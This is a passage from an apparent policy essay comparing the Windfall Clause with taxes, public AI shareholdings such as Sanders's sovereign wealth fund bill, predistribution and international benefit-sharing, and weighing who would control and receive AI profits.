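Governments might waste or steal the money. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 67% of respondents wanted a global AI fund to send cash straight to people, and only 9% preferred government grants or better public services. But when asked what they wanted for their own community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want the services but don't trust their governments to provide them. Conditions on the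 country dividend are meant to keep governments from misusing the money, but to enforce them, the fund would have to withhold money from badly run countries, whose residents probably need it most.

The Global Justice Fund would be much larger than the Windfall Clause. It would spend an average of 10.3% of world GDP a year between 2026 and 2060, according to the Global Justice Project's *Summary*, while the $488 billion from the Clause is 0.18% of the world GDP forecast for 2060. Under the Clause's illustrative brackets, a single company would need profits of about 27% of world GDP to owe as much as the Fund would spend. Compulsory taxes make the larger sum possible, but they also require the agreement among governments that the Clause was designed to do without. *The Global Justice Platform* (2026), the working paper behind the Fund, also proposes changing voting rights at the International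 Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

### Unelected people with a state's budget

Under the Clause, a few unelected people could control sums as large as a national budget. O'Keefe and colleagues largely concede this objection, agreeing that taxes passed by democratic institutions are often more legitimate. They also accept that the Clause shares the profits from advanced AI but leaves control of the technology with the company, and they set aside the question of who should have that control.

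In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) consider a world where machines do most of the work. They rank ways of sharing wealth by how much control ordinary people would have over the machines and companies that produce the income. Philanthropy ranks last because it gives people no control, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. The Clause is somewhat more secure than ordinary philanthropy, because the distributor can sue for the money. Trammell and Ho also point out that rich countries already support many people whose work the market values little, especially the elderly, and that such support could continue indefinitely. But unlike most of the elderly, people who depend on a foreign company's payments can't vote in the country their support comes from.

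The objection is more serious when the distributor has more discretion. It applies fully to the expert fund, whose managers could finance hospitals in one country and nothing in another. That makes the expert fund the hardest design to justify to the people it passes over, even though it is the most effective. The objection hardly applies to a trust that must divide its income equally, because the trustees have few choices to make.

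The strength of the objection also depends on what would happen to the money otherwise. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would put public shares in AI companies under a seven-member commission. Fortune (2026) reported that the president would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them. Americans elect the president and the Senate, but a farmer in Malawi would have no more influence over the commission than over a private foundation. For people in other countries, then, the objection applies to a national fund at least as much as to the Clause.

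Involving a government also doesn't guarantee that its people benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a Belgian company that made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large payment for social welfare. The governor refused because accepting would have drawn attention to how much the company had earned, and the Congolese had no say in the offer or the refusal.

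Foreign aid and the budgets of the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank together come to less than 0.4% of world GDP, and most of the people that money is meant to help have no vote on how it is spent. The $488 billion would be roughly half that share of the world economy. But if a signatory's profits reached 10% of world GDP, it would owe about 1.8% of world GDP, more than four times what the aid system spends now. Whoever distributed that money would hold political power. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that organisations with windfall money could counter a monopoly's lobbying. The monopoly's critics would welcome that, but it would make an unelected body a lobbyist too.

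One option is to change who decides as the fund grows. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 52% of respondents wanted a small team of experts to run a global fund at first, and 69% wanted a large representative council once it reached global scale. For choosing the council, 48% preferred selection based mainly on expertise, 34% preferred election and 11% preferred government appointment. Changing who decides would suit the Windfall Clause because a signatory's payments start small, and the contract could require a broader council once they passed a set amount. Some governments in the Global Majority want a vote of their own, which this would not give them. Someone would also have to pick the first experts, and the company signing the contract would be best placed to do so. Anthropic left the same question open for its public benefit fund.

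## The case for taxes and public shareholdings instead

Many people who want the public to share in AI profits prefer taxes or public ownership to the Windfall Clause, because a government can make companies pay even if they would not sign the clause voluntarily.

### Why a state might do better

Elected representatives would decide how to spend the money, and voters could remove them for spending it badly, which they couldn't do with a board of trustees or experts. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this and add that companies might comply better with a tax than with the Clause, because a state has far more resources and power than a charity.

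A tax also covers companies that would never have signed the Clause. This removes one of the Clause's main design problems, since a company doesn't fall behind domestic rivals that pay the same rate. A state can also tax chipmakers, cloud providers and ordinary businesses that use AI, so it matters less which companies end up with the profits.

A state can also tax AI profits before any one company earns 1% of gross world product (GWP). Under the Clause's illustrative brackets, five companies earning 0.9% of GWP each would together owe 0.04% of GWP. If they reported all their profits in the United States, the ordinary US corporate tax of 21% would raise about 0.95% of GWP, more than twenty times as much.

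### The reply from 2020

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Clause as an addition to taxes, not a substitute, and a private contract couldn't override a tax anyway. They proposed it partly because they didn't expect governments to agree on a tax that shared AI profits worldwide. A voluntary promise seemed easier to get started, and a company gets more credit for a gift than for obeying tax law.

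O'Keefe and colleagues also worried that if governments wait until the windfall arrives to tax it, the company will have enormous sums to spend on lobbying against the tax. An early promise avoids that fight, though they concede that the company could spend the same money on undermining the contract. Governments can act early too, but a later legislature can repeal a tax, whereas a company can't cancel a contract alone. Public shareholdings are somewhere in between, because a government could undo them only by taking shares away from its own voters.

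The Windfall Clause report's best argument against a national tax remains that it would mostly help the citizens of the country that levies it. Governments already pass over projects abroad that would do more good per dollar than what they fund at home. If some governments did spend the money better than charities, the Clause's distributor could give it to those governments. National bias is also why the report would more readily accept a global tax than a national one as a replacement for the Clause.

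Since then, American politicians have begun to discuss national measures on a scale that would have seemed very unlikely in 2020, but none of the main proposals is global.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most detailed proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the US Senate on June 18, 2026. It would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics or large AI models. The threshold is based on gross receipts, the money a company takes in before subtracting costs, so it includes AI companies that don't yet make a profit (Reason, 2026).

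These companies would pay in new shares. A company with 100 shares would create 100 more and give them to a fund in the US Treasury. The existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The new shares would have to match the old ones class by class, so the fund would get half the votes even where founders hold shares with extra votes.

O'Keefe and colleagues had considered a similar fund that would buy shares, and doubted that it could get real control. Directors could stop it with a "poison pill", a rule that dilutes the stake of any buyer who acquires more than a set portion of a company, often as little as 10 to 15%. At Alphabet, Google's parent, the share structure made it impossible to buy control. Sanders's bill avoids both obstacles by overriding the companies' rules.

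Part of what Sanders calls a one-time tax would continue. Whenever a company issued more shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. This would close a gap in the share-based version of the Clause, where exempting later investors could shrink the public's stake to almost nothing. A company that paid too little would owe enough shares to raise the fund's stake to 60%. A company with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days, and the fund would take half of the AI business only. Ninety days is very little time to break up a company the size of Alphabet.

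Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care, education and housing. Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and could begin by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 per person if Congress spends none of it on services. That would replace only about 3% of the wages of American workers, who earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect.

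It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The blogger Cameron (2026) points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies pay very small dividends because they reinvest their profits. Under the bill, payouts must not require the fund to sell its shares. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. The fund could use its votes to demand those dividends, choose to sell some shares anyway, or pay people much less.

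If the companies lost value, the fund would lose half of whatever they lost, and its payments would shrink. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not, but that is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. Alaska's annual dividend, the bill's own example of such payments, fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

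BillTrack50's page on the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), lists one sponsor and no action since the day Sanders introduced it, when the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee. Roll Call (2026) called the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, after which Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

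### Trump's contribution and OpenAI's fund

President Trump likes the general idea but hasn't settled on a version of it. In June 2026 he said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". Chow reported that when Trump hinted at a contribution in July, he told his treasury secretary, "You know what I'm talking about", and then declined to explain what form it would take. When TIME magazine asked him in October about a national stake in AI companies, Cameron quotes him as answering, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Under Trump the government has already taken stakes in as many as thirty companies, including the chipmaker Intel.

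OpenAI published its own plan in April 2026. The main passage, which Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, calls for a Public Wealth Fund that gives every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. The fund could pay its returns directly to citizens. It could invest both in AI companies and in the many other businesses that adopt AI, which makes it safer than Sanders's fund, whose shares would probably all fall together if AI disappointed investors. Norway's oil fund spreads its risk in the same way, by investing in thousands of companies around the world.

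But OpenAI doesn't settle who would put the money in. It leaves that for governments and AI companies to work out together, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "early and exploratory". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has elsewhere suggested that companies above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If the fund never sold any and a company issued no other new shares, the fund would own about 22% of it after ten years and half after about 27. (OpenAI has also reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its own shares, as Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, noted.)

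### Taxing something other than wages

Some proposals are for more ordinary taxes. OpenAI's paper also recommends higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's October 2025 list of possible policies included taxes on computing power or on the output of AI models, value-added taxes, and national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

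The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that governments might need new taxes because they now rely heavily on taxing wages, which would shrink if machines did most of the work. Taxes on consumption could replace this revenue at first, because people would still buy things even if their income no longer came from work. Later, AI systems might use much of what they produce to build more AI systems, leaving a smaller share of the economy for people to consume. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems themselves.

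A country without AI companies can also charge value-added tax on the AI services its people buy from abroad. But those buyers would probably pay most of the tax through higher prices, so it would take little from foreign shareholders.

### A British bargain

Britain isn't home to the largest AI companies, but it has infrastructure and data they want. In August 2026, *A Piece of the Machine*, by the Labour MP Byrne (2026), proposed a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains private companies make with the help of public money, infrastructure or data. Electricity is the clearest example. Some companies face a wait until 2033 to connect a data center to the grid, and a government that shortened the wait could ask for something in return. The new fund would expand Britain's Sovereign AI fund, which has £500 million to back British AI firms (Henrys, *Tech secretary to launch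 £500 million Sovereign AI Unit*). A similar plan in LabourList (2026) would license public data instead of selling it and put the royalties, and sometimes shares, into a national fund.

Other countries could copy this without waiting for the US government, but they would need something to bargain with. Byrne describes Britain as the world's third-largest AI market, with at least 500 data centers. A country with few customers and frequent power cuts would get much worse terms, or the companies might not come at all.

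| Proposal | What the public takes, and when | Who pays | Who benefits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of each company's shares, starting 90 days after enactment | AI companies with receipts above $200 million | People in the United States | In committee; lapses in January 2027 |
| Trump's "contribution" | Undecided | AI companies | Americans | No terms as of October 2026 |
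| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Undecided | Undecided | American citizens | A company's proposal |
| Byrne's dividend fund | Part of the gains from projects that use public assets | Companies that receive the help | The British public | One MP's proposal |

All four would benefit the people of one country. Sanders's bill declares that AI comes from the collective knowledge of humanity and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but it reserves the money for people in the United States.

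### What the polls show

Most Americans seem to like the idea of public ownership. The polling firm Verasight surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,690 adults about a proposal to transfer half the stock of the largest AI companies to a publicly controlled fund. Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, reports that 69% supported it, or 64% when the question linked the policy to Sanders. As Tilo describes it, the question didn't mention any cost. Support might be lower if people first heard that the shares in their pension funds could lose half their value.

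The same people were less sure about the government's judgment. About 49% wanted the government to have the final say on safety standards, but only 30% trusted it more than the leading developers to decide whether a model was safe to release. This is a problem for a bill that would put government-appointed directors on the board of every large AI company.

The British evidence Byrne cites is about people's worries rather than any particular fund. In a May 2026 poll by the Policy Institute at King's College London, 65% of the public thought the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected society to share them fairly.

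### Would an owner regulate its own companies?

*Prospect* objects that a government that owned hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would have more reason to protect the companies than to regulate them. It points to Norway, which has a good environmental record in many ways but still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic. It also suggests that Altman would consider 5% of OpenAI a bargain price for protection from regulation.

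The technology researchers Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier would rather have governments regulate AI companies the way they regulate airlines and drug companies, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* explains. They also want public institutions to build their own AI. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) gives the example of Apertus, a model that is much weaker than the best commercial ones but far more transparent. Public models like this could put pressure on companies without giving the state a financial interest in their profits.

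Senator Sanders wants the fund to make the companies safer. Its directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it. The seven commissioners who ran the fund couldn't own AI shares or work for an AI company for five years after leaving.

Cameron thinks this plan contradicts itself, because the government would have to sell its shares to get much money from them, and would then lose its votes. He overstates the problem, since an owner can vote and collect dividends at the same time. But a safety rule that reduced profits would also reduce the payment to every household, and people would complain to politicians. The corporate tax already gives the government an interest in high profits, though a 21% tax gives it a much smaller interest than owning half of the company would.

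The commission would also have to resist political pressure. The Hoover Institution argues that finding independent managers is harder than accumulating public wealth. Under Sanders's bill, the president would choose all seven commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. But a party that controlled both chambers of Congress would still draw up every list.

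### Borrowing to invest

Norway built its fund from oil money, but the US government spends more than it collects. Economists on the left and right have warned that it would have to borrow to buy shares, *Prospect* reports. The public would then gain only if the shares earned more than the interest on the debt, and could lose a great deal if AI companies did badly. Neither Trump nor OpenAI has said where the money for such investments would come from (Fortune, 2026).

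Sanders's bill avoids borrowing because the government would take the shares without paying for them. But O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies could challenge a government acquisition of their shares as a taking of private property, for which the US Constitution requires fair compensation. The bill calls the levy an excise tax, which may help the government in court. If the companies won and the government still wanted the shares, it might have to borrow something like $7 trillion.

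### Would the companies leave?

Analysts told The Center Square that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill does contain rules against moving abroad. If an American AI company moved its headquarters overseas, the government could still tax it as American if its old shareholders held more than half of the new company. It could also do so if the managers stayed mainly in the United States along with at least a quarter of the staff, pay, assets or income. Companies that do substantial business in their new home country are exempt from these rules.

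These rules would probably keep most existing companies from leaving, but they wouldn't stop founders from starting new ones in London or Singapore, and the continuing levy on new shares would give them a good reason to. A company that sold $1 billion of new shares would have to give the fund another $1 billion of shares for free, so it would need to turn the money it raised into more than $2 billion of value before its existing shareholders gained anything. An established company could avoid the levy by borrowing or reinvesting its profits, but a young one usually has no profits and can't borrow much.

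The American Action Forum expects the plan to slow innovation, which seems likely for young companies. Senator Sanders might not mind, since he wants the public to have the power to slow AI down. But the slowdown would happen mainly in the United States unless other countries charged a similar levy. If every country with an AI industry did so, founders would have no better place to start a company, but that would require an agreement including both the United States and China.

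## The case for sharing AI itself rather than its profits

Under the Windfall Clause, as under a tax on profits, a company shares part of its profits after earning them. In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue that this is too late. They favour predistribution, which means arranging beforehand who owns, uses and earns from a technology, so that there is less to redistribute later. Manning works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published the Windfall Clause report. Huang co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project and is a researcher at Anthropic.

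### Why a windfall may come too late

A company has to be enormous before it owes much under the Clause. Huang and Manning compare such a company with the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly that the US government eventually broke up. Bell's revenue peaked in the 1970s at a little under 2% of US GDP, or about 0.4% of world GDP. Relative to the world economy, a company at the windfall threshold would have profits two and a half times as large as Bell's peak revenue.

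Huang and Manning expect a company that rich to have the political power to overturn the contract, get around it or ignore it. Their later essay, *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, gives the same warning about taxes, as O'Keefe and colleagues had in 2020.

A company that shares its AI profits still owns the AI. The gap between owners and everyone else reopens each year, so the payments can never stop. People who live on those payments would also have little power to defend them. Employers compromise with workers partly because they need their labor, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes. Both reasons would weaken if AI produced most of the wealth. Huang and Manning think the problem could be worst between countries, since a poor country might become permanently dependent on foreign owners.

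They conclude that policy should spread ownership, use and skills early, while most people still have some bargaining power. A public fund could hold shares in AI companies for citizens. Developers could charge less in poor countries, and international funds could pay for electricity, internet connections and computing power. They model these proposals on the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans.

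Under the Clause's illustrative brackets, a company with profits of 10% of GWP would pay 1.81% of GWP, which is about 18% of its profits. Huang and Manning write that it would give away about 1.81% of its profits, which understates the payment about tenfold. Their worry about concentration still applies, because the company would keep more than four-fifths of its profits before tax.

A more serious difficulty is that they also expect governments to break up or nationalise such a company before it reaches the threshold. A government strong enough to do that could also tax the company or enforce its contract. If no government were strong enough, early sharing might not last either, because the company could raise its prices or cut off access. The argument works best if a government can protect what people already own but can't take anything new from the company. This is quite plausible, since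 passing a new tax is usually harder than leaving existing property alone.

Someone also has to pay for predistribution now, whereas the Clause costs a signatory little until the profits exist. Acting early doesn't by itself get help across borders either, since the US government spent the GI Bill's money on Americans.

Some economists object that predistribution always reduces efficiency more than redistribution does. They argue that changing the rules of the market discourages as much work as a tax on high incomes that moves the same amount of income, and also makes the market itself less efficient. LPE Project's *After Neoliberalism* replies that people may respond differently to the two policies and that the losses don't always add together. It also cites research that attributes Europe's lower inequality, compared with the United States, to predistribution. That research is useful evidence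 about economies in which most people earn wages, but weak evidence about one in which they can't.

### When access doesn't pay for food

Suppose AI can do almost any job for a few cents and everyone can use it. A bookkeeper in Dhaka now has an excellent AI bookkeeper, but so do all her former clients. She can't earn a living by selling them something they already have. The income goes to whoever owns what is still scarce, such as chips, energy and land.

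Huang and Manning answer that people in such a world could own a share of AI assets, delegate work to AI, or use it for purposes other than work. Owning assets would clearly provide an income. Delegating work would do so only if a person's AI produced something that customers couldn't get just as cheaply from their own. In the extreme case, then, predistribution depends mostly on ownership, which public shareholdings could provide. But the main proposals for public shareholdings would each benefit only one country's people.

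Access to AI would still help the bookkeeper, who could get free medical advice and teaching even with no income. But advice and teaching are no substitute for housing and sewers. Katya Klinova, who leads work on AI for humanitarian aid and development at the UN Secretary-General's Innovation Lab, points out that smartphones are already common in villages where houses have dirt floors and no sanitation.

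Countries that compete on cheap labour face the same problem as the bookkeeper. *AI and the Future of Development* gives the examples of Bangladesh in textiles and Vietnam in electronics. But AI might help workers instead of replacing them. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, estimates in *Leveraging AI for productivity and workers’ empowerment* (2025) that AI could affect 40% of jobs worldwide. It thinks good policy could reverse the shift of value from workers to owners.

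If AI does mostly help workers, access could be worth as much as the Clause. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise Sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over ten years under the right conditions. The region produces very roughly $1,600 per person a year, so 4% is about $65, close to the $49 a year each person would get if the $488 billion were shared equally. The extra output wouldn't depend on any company earning a windfall, but much of it might go to people who already had electricity, education and a business.

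The World Bank is far more optimistic. It has said AI could let developing countries achieve a century of development in a decade if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. Those gaps are very large, and it is hard to see how both forecasts could be right.

### Money, access or the means to build AI

Benefit-sharing is a broader idea than predistribution or the Clause. Dennis, Manning and colleagues use the term in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* for any effort to support and speed up other countries' access to the benefits of AI. They compare three things that countries could share.

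| What a country receives | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the money from AI | It can spend the money on whatever it needs | Hard to set up, and may give it no part in developing AI |
| Use of AI models | Relatively easy to arrange | Needs controls to prevent misuse |
| Resources for building AI, such as computing power | It can develop AI of its own | May spread dangerous technology and slow the leading developers |

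Dennis and colleagues list pledges like the Windfall Clause, in which companies promise to give away profits above a threshold, as one way to share money. They expect a full programme to combine several approaches. But Manning said on the Lawfare podcast that sharing resources or models would conflict with many other incentives. A company that might pay a small share of its profits to a fund could be much less willing to help build a competitor.

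*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes sharing both money and technology. The framework has three parts: redistributing the economic gains, transferring technology and building countries' capacity to use it, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust is a co-author.

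The last two parts are hard to combine. A country that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers can keep using and adapting it whatever the developer does. That gives the country the most independence, but nobody can recall the model if it turns out to help people make weapons. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor it and cut off people who misuse it, but it can also cut off a whole country. Somebody also has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to share. If the companies that own the models and their home states decide, other governments may suspect them of protecting their lead.

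Adan and colleagues also set out prerequisites that Global Majority states must meet before they can benefit. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes the minimum a country needs: skilled people, some computing power, usable data, existing models that it can adapt, a national strategy, and partners abroad. Countries in the lowest of the UN's five tiers have few or none of these, and often lack reliable electricity and internet connections. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

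Giving everyone a free account would help some people much more than others. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of a November 2026 brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI, reports that systems perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages. In some languages with little training data, users can also get around safety protections more easily. A country needs people who can test for such failures before a ministry or hospital relies on a system, but it doesn't need to build the most advanced models itself. According to the brief, AI designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture has already produced documented benefits.

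### AI built for poor countries

Klinova thinks access, cheaper goods and redistribution would probably not be enough, even together. She wants a large, deliberate push for "pro-development AI", meaning AI designed by and with people in lower-income countries to address the problems there.

Her example is a system that is good at discovering drugs. Companies have long neglected diseases found mainly in poor countries because the patients can't pay much, and a company with the new system would have the same reason to neglect them. Perhaps everyone could use the technology, but nobody would pay to develop treatments for these diseases with it. Huang and Manning suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which donors promise to buy a product if someone develops it.

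Sometimes the technology that lower-income countries need may not exist yet. Many people in these countries work in small services and informal businesses, where low productivity is a major obstacle to growth. Klinova doubts that language models, which are promising for office work, will do much to raise productivity there. She would start with a problem like this one and build tools for it, which would probably be quite narrow. She would judge them by new tests, such as how much a service worker produces with the tool's help.

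Klinova lists many obstacles. Researchers prefer to build on what already works, and nobody has agreed which new capabilities would help poor countries most. Existing models can be expensive to use, handle some languages badly or be unavailable in certain countries. Investment, data and expertise are also scarce. She proposes a platform to bring funders, companies and governments together, and her lab has been developing a prototype called DISHA. Her employer would presumably benefit from this effort, but the drug example is convincing even without DISHA.

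Her case depends partly on how capable general AI becomes. If it can soon do nearly every job, she accepts that poor countries will need new capabilities less and access and redistribution more. But someone would still have to pay to put those capabilities to use where customers are poor. A Windfall Clause distributor could cover that cost, so her proposal competes with the Clause less than it first appears.

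### What governments have asked for

In public, Global Majority governments often ask for a say in the rules for AI. In September 2026 the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the UN Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, asked who designs AI, who benefits and who bears the risks. At a July 2025 meeting in Brazil, the leaders of the BRICS countries, a group that includes India and China, called for the UN to lead in governing AI. *AI and the Global South* (2026), from the South Centre, a research body that belongs to developing countries, urges them to write flexible AI rules suited to their needs.

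Wagner's complaint applies to some kinds of benefit-sharing as well as to the Clause, because a country that receives only cheap access is still just a user. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* describes an alternative based on India's digital payment system, which many banks and apps share. Countries would make data, models and the software connections to them widely available as public infrastructure, so that local businesses could build on them. Some governments also want more power to tax foreign technology companies, a subject of separate UN talks.

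African governments have asked for the largest sum, a $60 billion fund for the continent that a summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up in early 2025. According to the UN's report on financing, several such funds have been announced without an identified source of money. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from recently announced funding.

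The UN's plan is much smaller. In 2024 an advisory body recommended a global fund to give every country a minimum capacity in AI. The 2025 report proposed starting with $1 billion to $3 billion, mainly from governments and philanthropies, to move a group of countries out of the lowest tier in two to four years. Donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would guide the spending, and independent experts would assess the projects.

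In Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set the target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). Split evenly among the 92 countries the UN classes as vulnerable, that would be about $33 million each. This could pay for training and a modest computing center, but not for a system that competes with those of the leading companies.

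The fund has moved slowly since then. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the initiatives Guterres announced in Geneva in early July. Yet on July 17 he was still promising to present recommendations for it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). In late November, EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* described it as his proposal. None of these accounts mentions any money pledged to it. Guterres is stepping down, so his successor will have to raise the $3 billion.

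A related network for sharing expertise has done better, growing from more than 20 nominated centres in July to 27 in November, though nominating a centre costs much less than paying into a fund.

Technology companies could finance the fund without waiting for a windfall. The UN report suggests that a group of them donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. Unitaid, a global health body, has raised more than $2.5 billion from a charge on airline tickets, but it has taken since 2006 to do so, and passengers had to pay the charge.

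Private money has arrived faster. AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1.2b* (2026) reported in September that the foundation had pledged US$1 billion to improve access to AI (the headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars). That is a third of what the UN was seeking from everyone, and the foundation didn't need any government's agreement to pledge it.

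### What poorer countries can bargain with

According to the UN report, the leading AI countries need access to varied data, new uses and foreign markets to keep innovating. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, can reasonably ask a company to build data centers or train local engineers in return for access to its market. But a small country that blocked the same company would probably hurt its own businesses more than it hurt the company.

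Data is hard to bargain with more than once. A government might offer a company thousands of hours of recorded speech in return for cheap access, but once the company has trained on the recordings, it doesn't need the government any more. Neighbours can also undercut each other. If Kenya asked a high price for Swahili data, Tanzania could sell similar data for less.

Minerals give the countries that mine them less bargaining power than they seem to. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but cobalt goes mainly into batteries, and most of it is refined in China. A country that withheld its minerals would also lose income while buyers looked for other suppliers. Energy is more directly useful because data centers need so much of it, but that helps the Gulf states, which have cheap energy and money to invest, far more than countries that can't supply their own people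 with reliable electricity. A Gulf state that attracts a data center also has little reason to demand better terms for poorer countries such as Malawi.

Poorer countries' main advantage is their number of votes at the UN. The G77, their main negotiating group, has more than 130 members, enough to win a vote in the General Assembly. They also care about AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) found that 128 of 194 speeches mentioned it in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The Assembly has already created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but it can't make a company or a government pay.

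The United States has also openly opposed global governance of AI. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that talks on AI must not "drift toward global governance". In his own speech, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported.

Countries could still trade their cooperation on safety for a share of the benefits. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the US government offer money or monitored access to advanced models to states that join an agreement on safe AI development. Even a country with no chips, minerals or large market would then have something to trade. This depends on the US government wanting such an agreement, and Trump's speech suggests it isn't eager for a global one. The US would also make each country a separate offer,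 so those that signed first might get the best terms.

Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that benefit-sharing designed around American interests could further concentrate power in the United States and China and do little for other countries' independence. A joint position would help those countries, but it would have to suit India, which can offer a market; the Gulf states, which can offer capital; and Tuvalu, which can offer neither. Many governments may also prefer a modest deal now to a better one they would get only if all of them held out.

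### Would it be aid all over again?

Critics of a company-run fund fear that it would create the same dependence as foreign aid. Klinova similarly says that redistribution relies on powerful actors being willing to keep sharing. This objection is partly right, but it applies much more to some designs than to others.

Donor governments can reduce aid whenever their budgets or politics change. The Clause would bind signatories by contract, but the amount each owed would still depend on its profits. If a signatory's profits fell from 2% of gross world product to 1%, its payment would fall by more than 95%. Few aid programmes shrink that much in a year. A distributor that wanted to pay a steady income would have to save heavily in good years.

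Dependence also concerns who decides how to use the money. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which the UN report takes as a model, relies on donors, but people in the recipient countries design the programmes. Its board includes those countries' governments and people affected by the diseases. The fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. *Despite Funding Cuts, Global Fund Sustains Progress Against HIV, TB And Malaria* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the countries the fund supports put over a million more people on HIV treatment despite the cuts. That suggests an outside fund can leave countries with clinics and staff that keep working when money gets tighter, though the results might look worse after several years of cuts.

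An AI company that chose an expert fund's managers and projects would have more control over it than any single donor has over the AIDS fund. A trust that paid everyone equally would largely avoid this problem, and it also avoids the objection to unelected managers.

Sharing AI can also create dependence. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), written by think tanks that advise the G7, says many countries have few alternatives to outside providers that largely fail to meet their needs. If a tax office or hospital network runs on a foreign model, losing access could stop its work the same day, while a late payment from a fund would usually leave some time to adjust. A country can reduce this risk by running models on its own computers, but that takes engineers, chips and electricity that the poorest countries lack.

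The UN wants its fund to have clear goals and to close once it has met them. A fund that trains engineers and connects schools can do this, because the engineers keep their skills after the money stops. A fund that replaces people's wages can't close unless they find work again or own something that provides an income.

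## Whether the gains will appear as one company's profits

The Windfall Clause pays out only if a single signatory reports enormous profits. AI could make the world much richer without that happening, because the gains could go to the people who use AI, to the companies that supply its developers, or to dozens of rivals that each earn a little.

Suppose a shop used to pay $1,000 a year for bookkeeping that an AI system can now do, and the system costs its developer $100 a year to run. If no other company sells such a system, the developer can charge $900 and make $800. If a rival sells a similar one, the price might fall to $110, and the shop keeps most of the gain. If chips are scarce, the chipmaker can raise its prices until it takes most of the profit. Bookkeeping becomes cheaper to do in all three cases, but a developer that had signed the Clause would report a large profit only in the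 first.

### The case for one big winner

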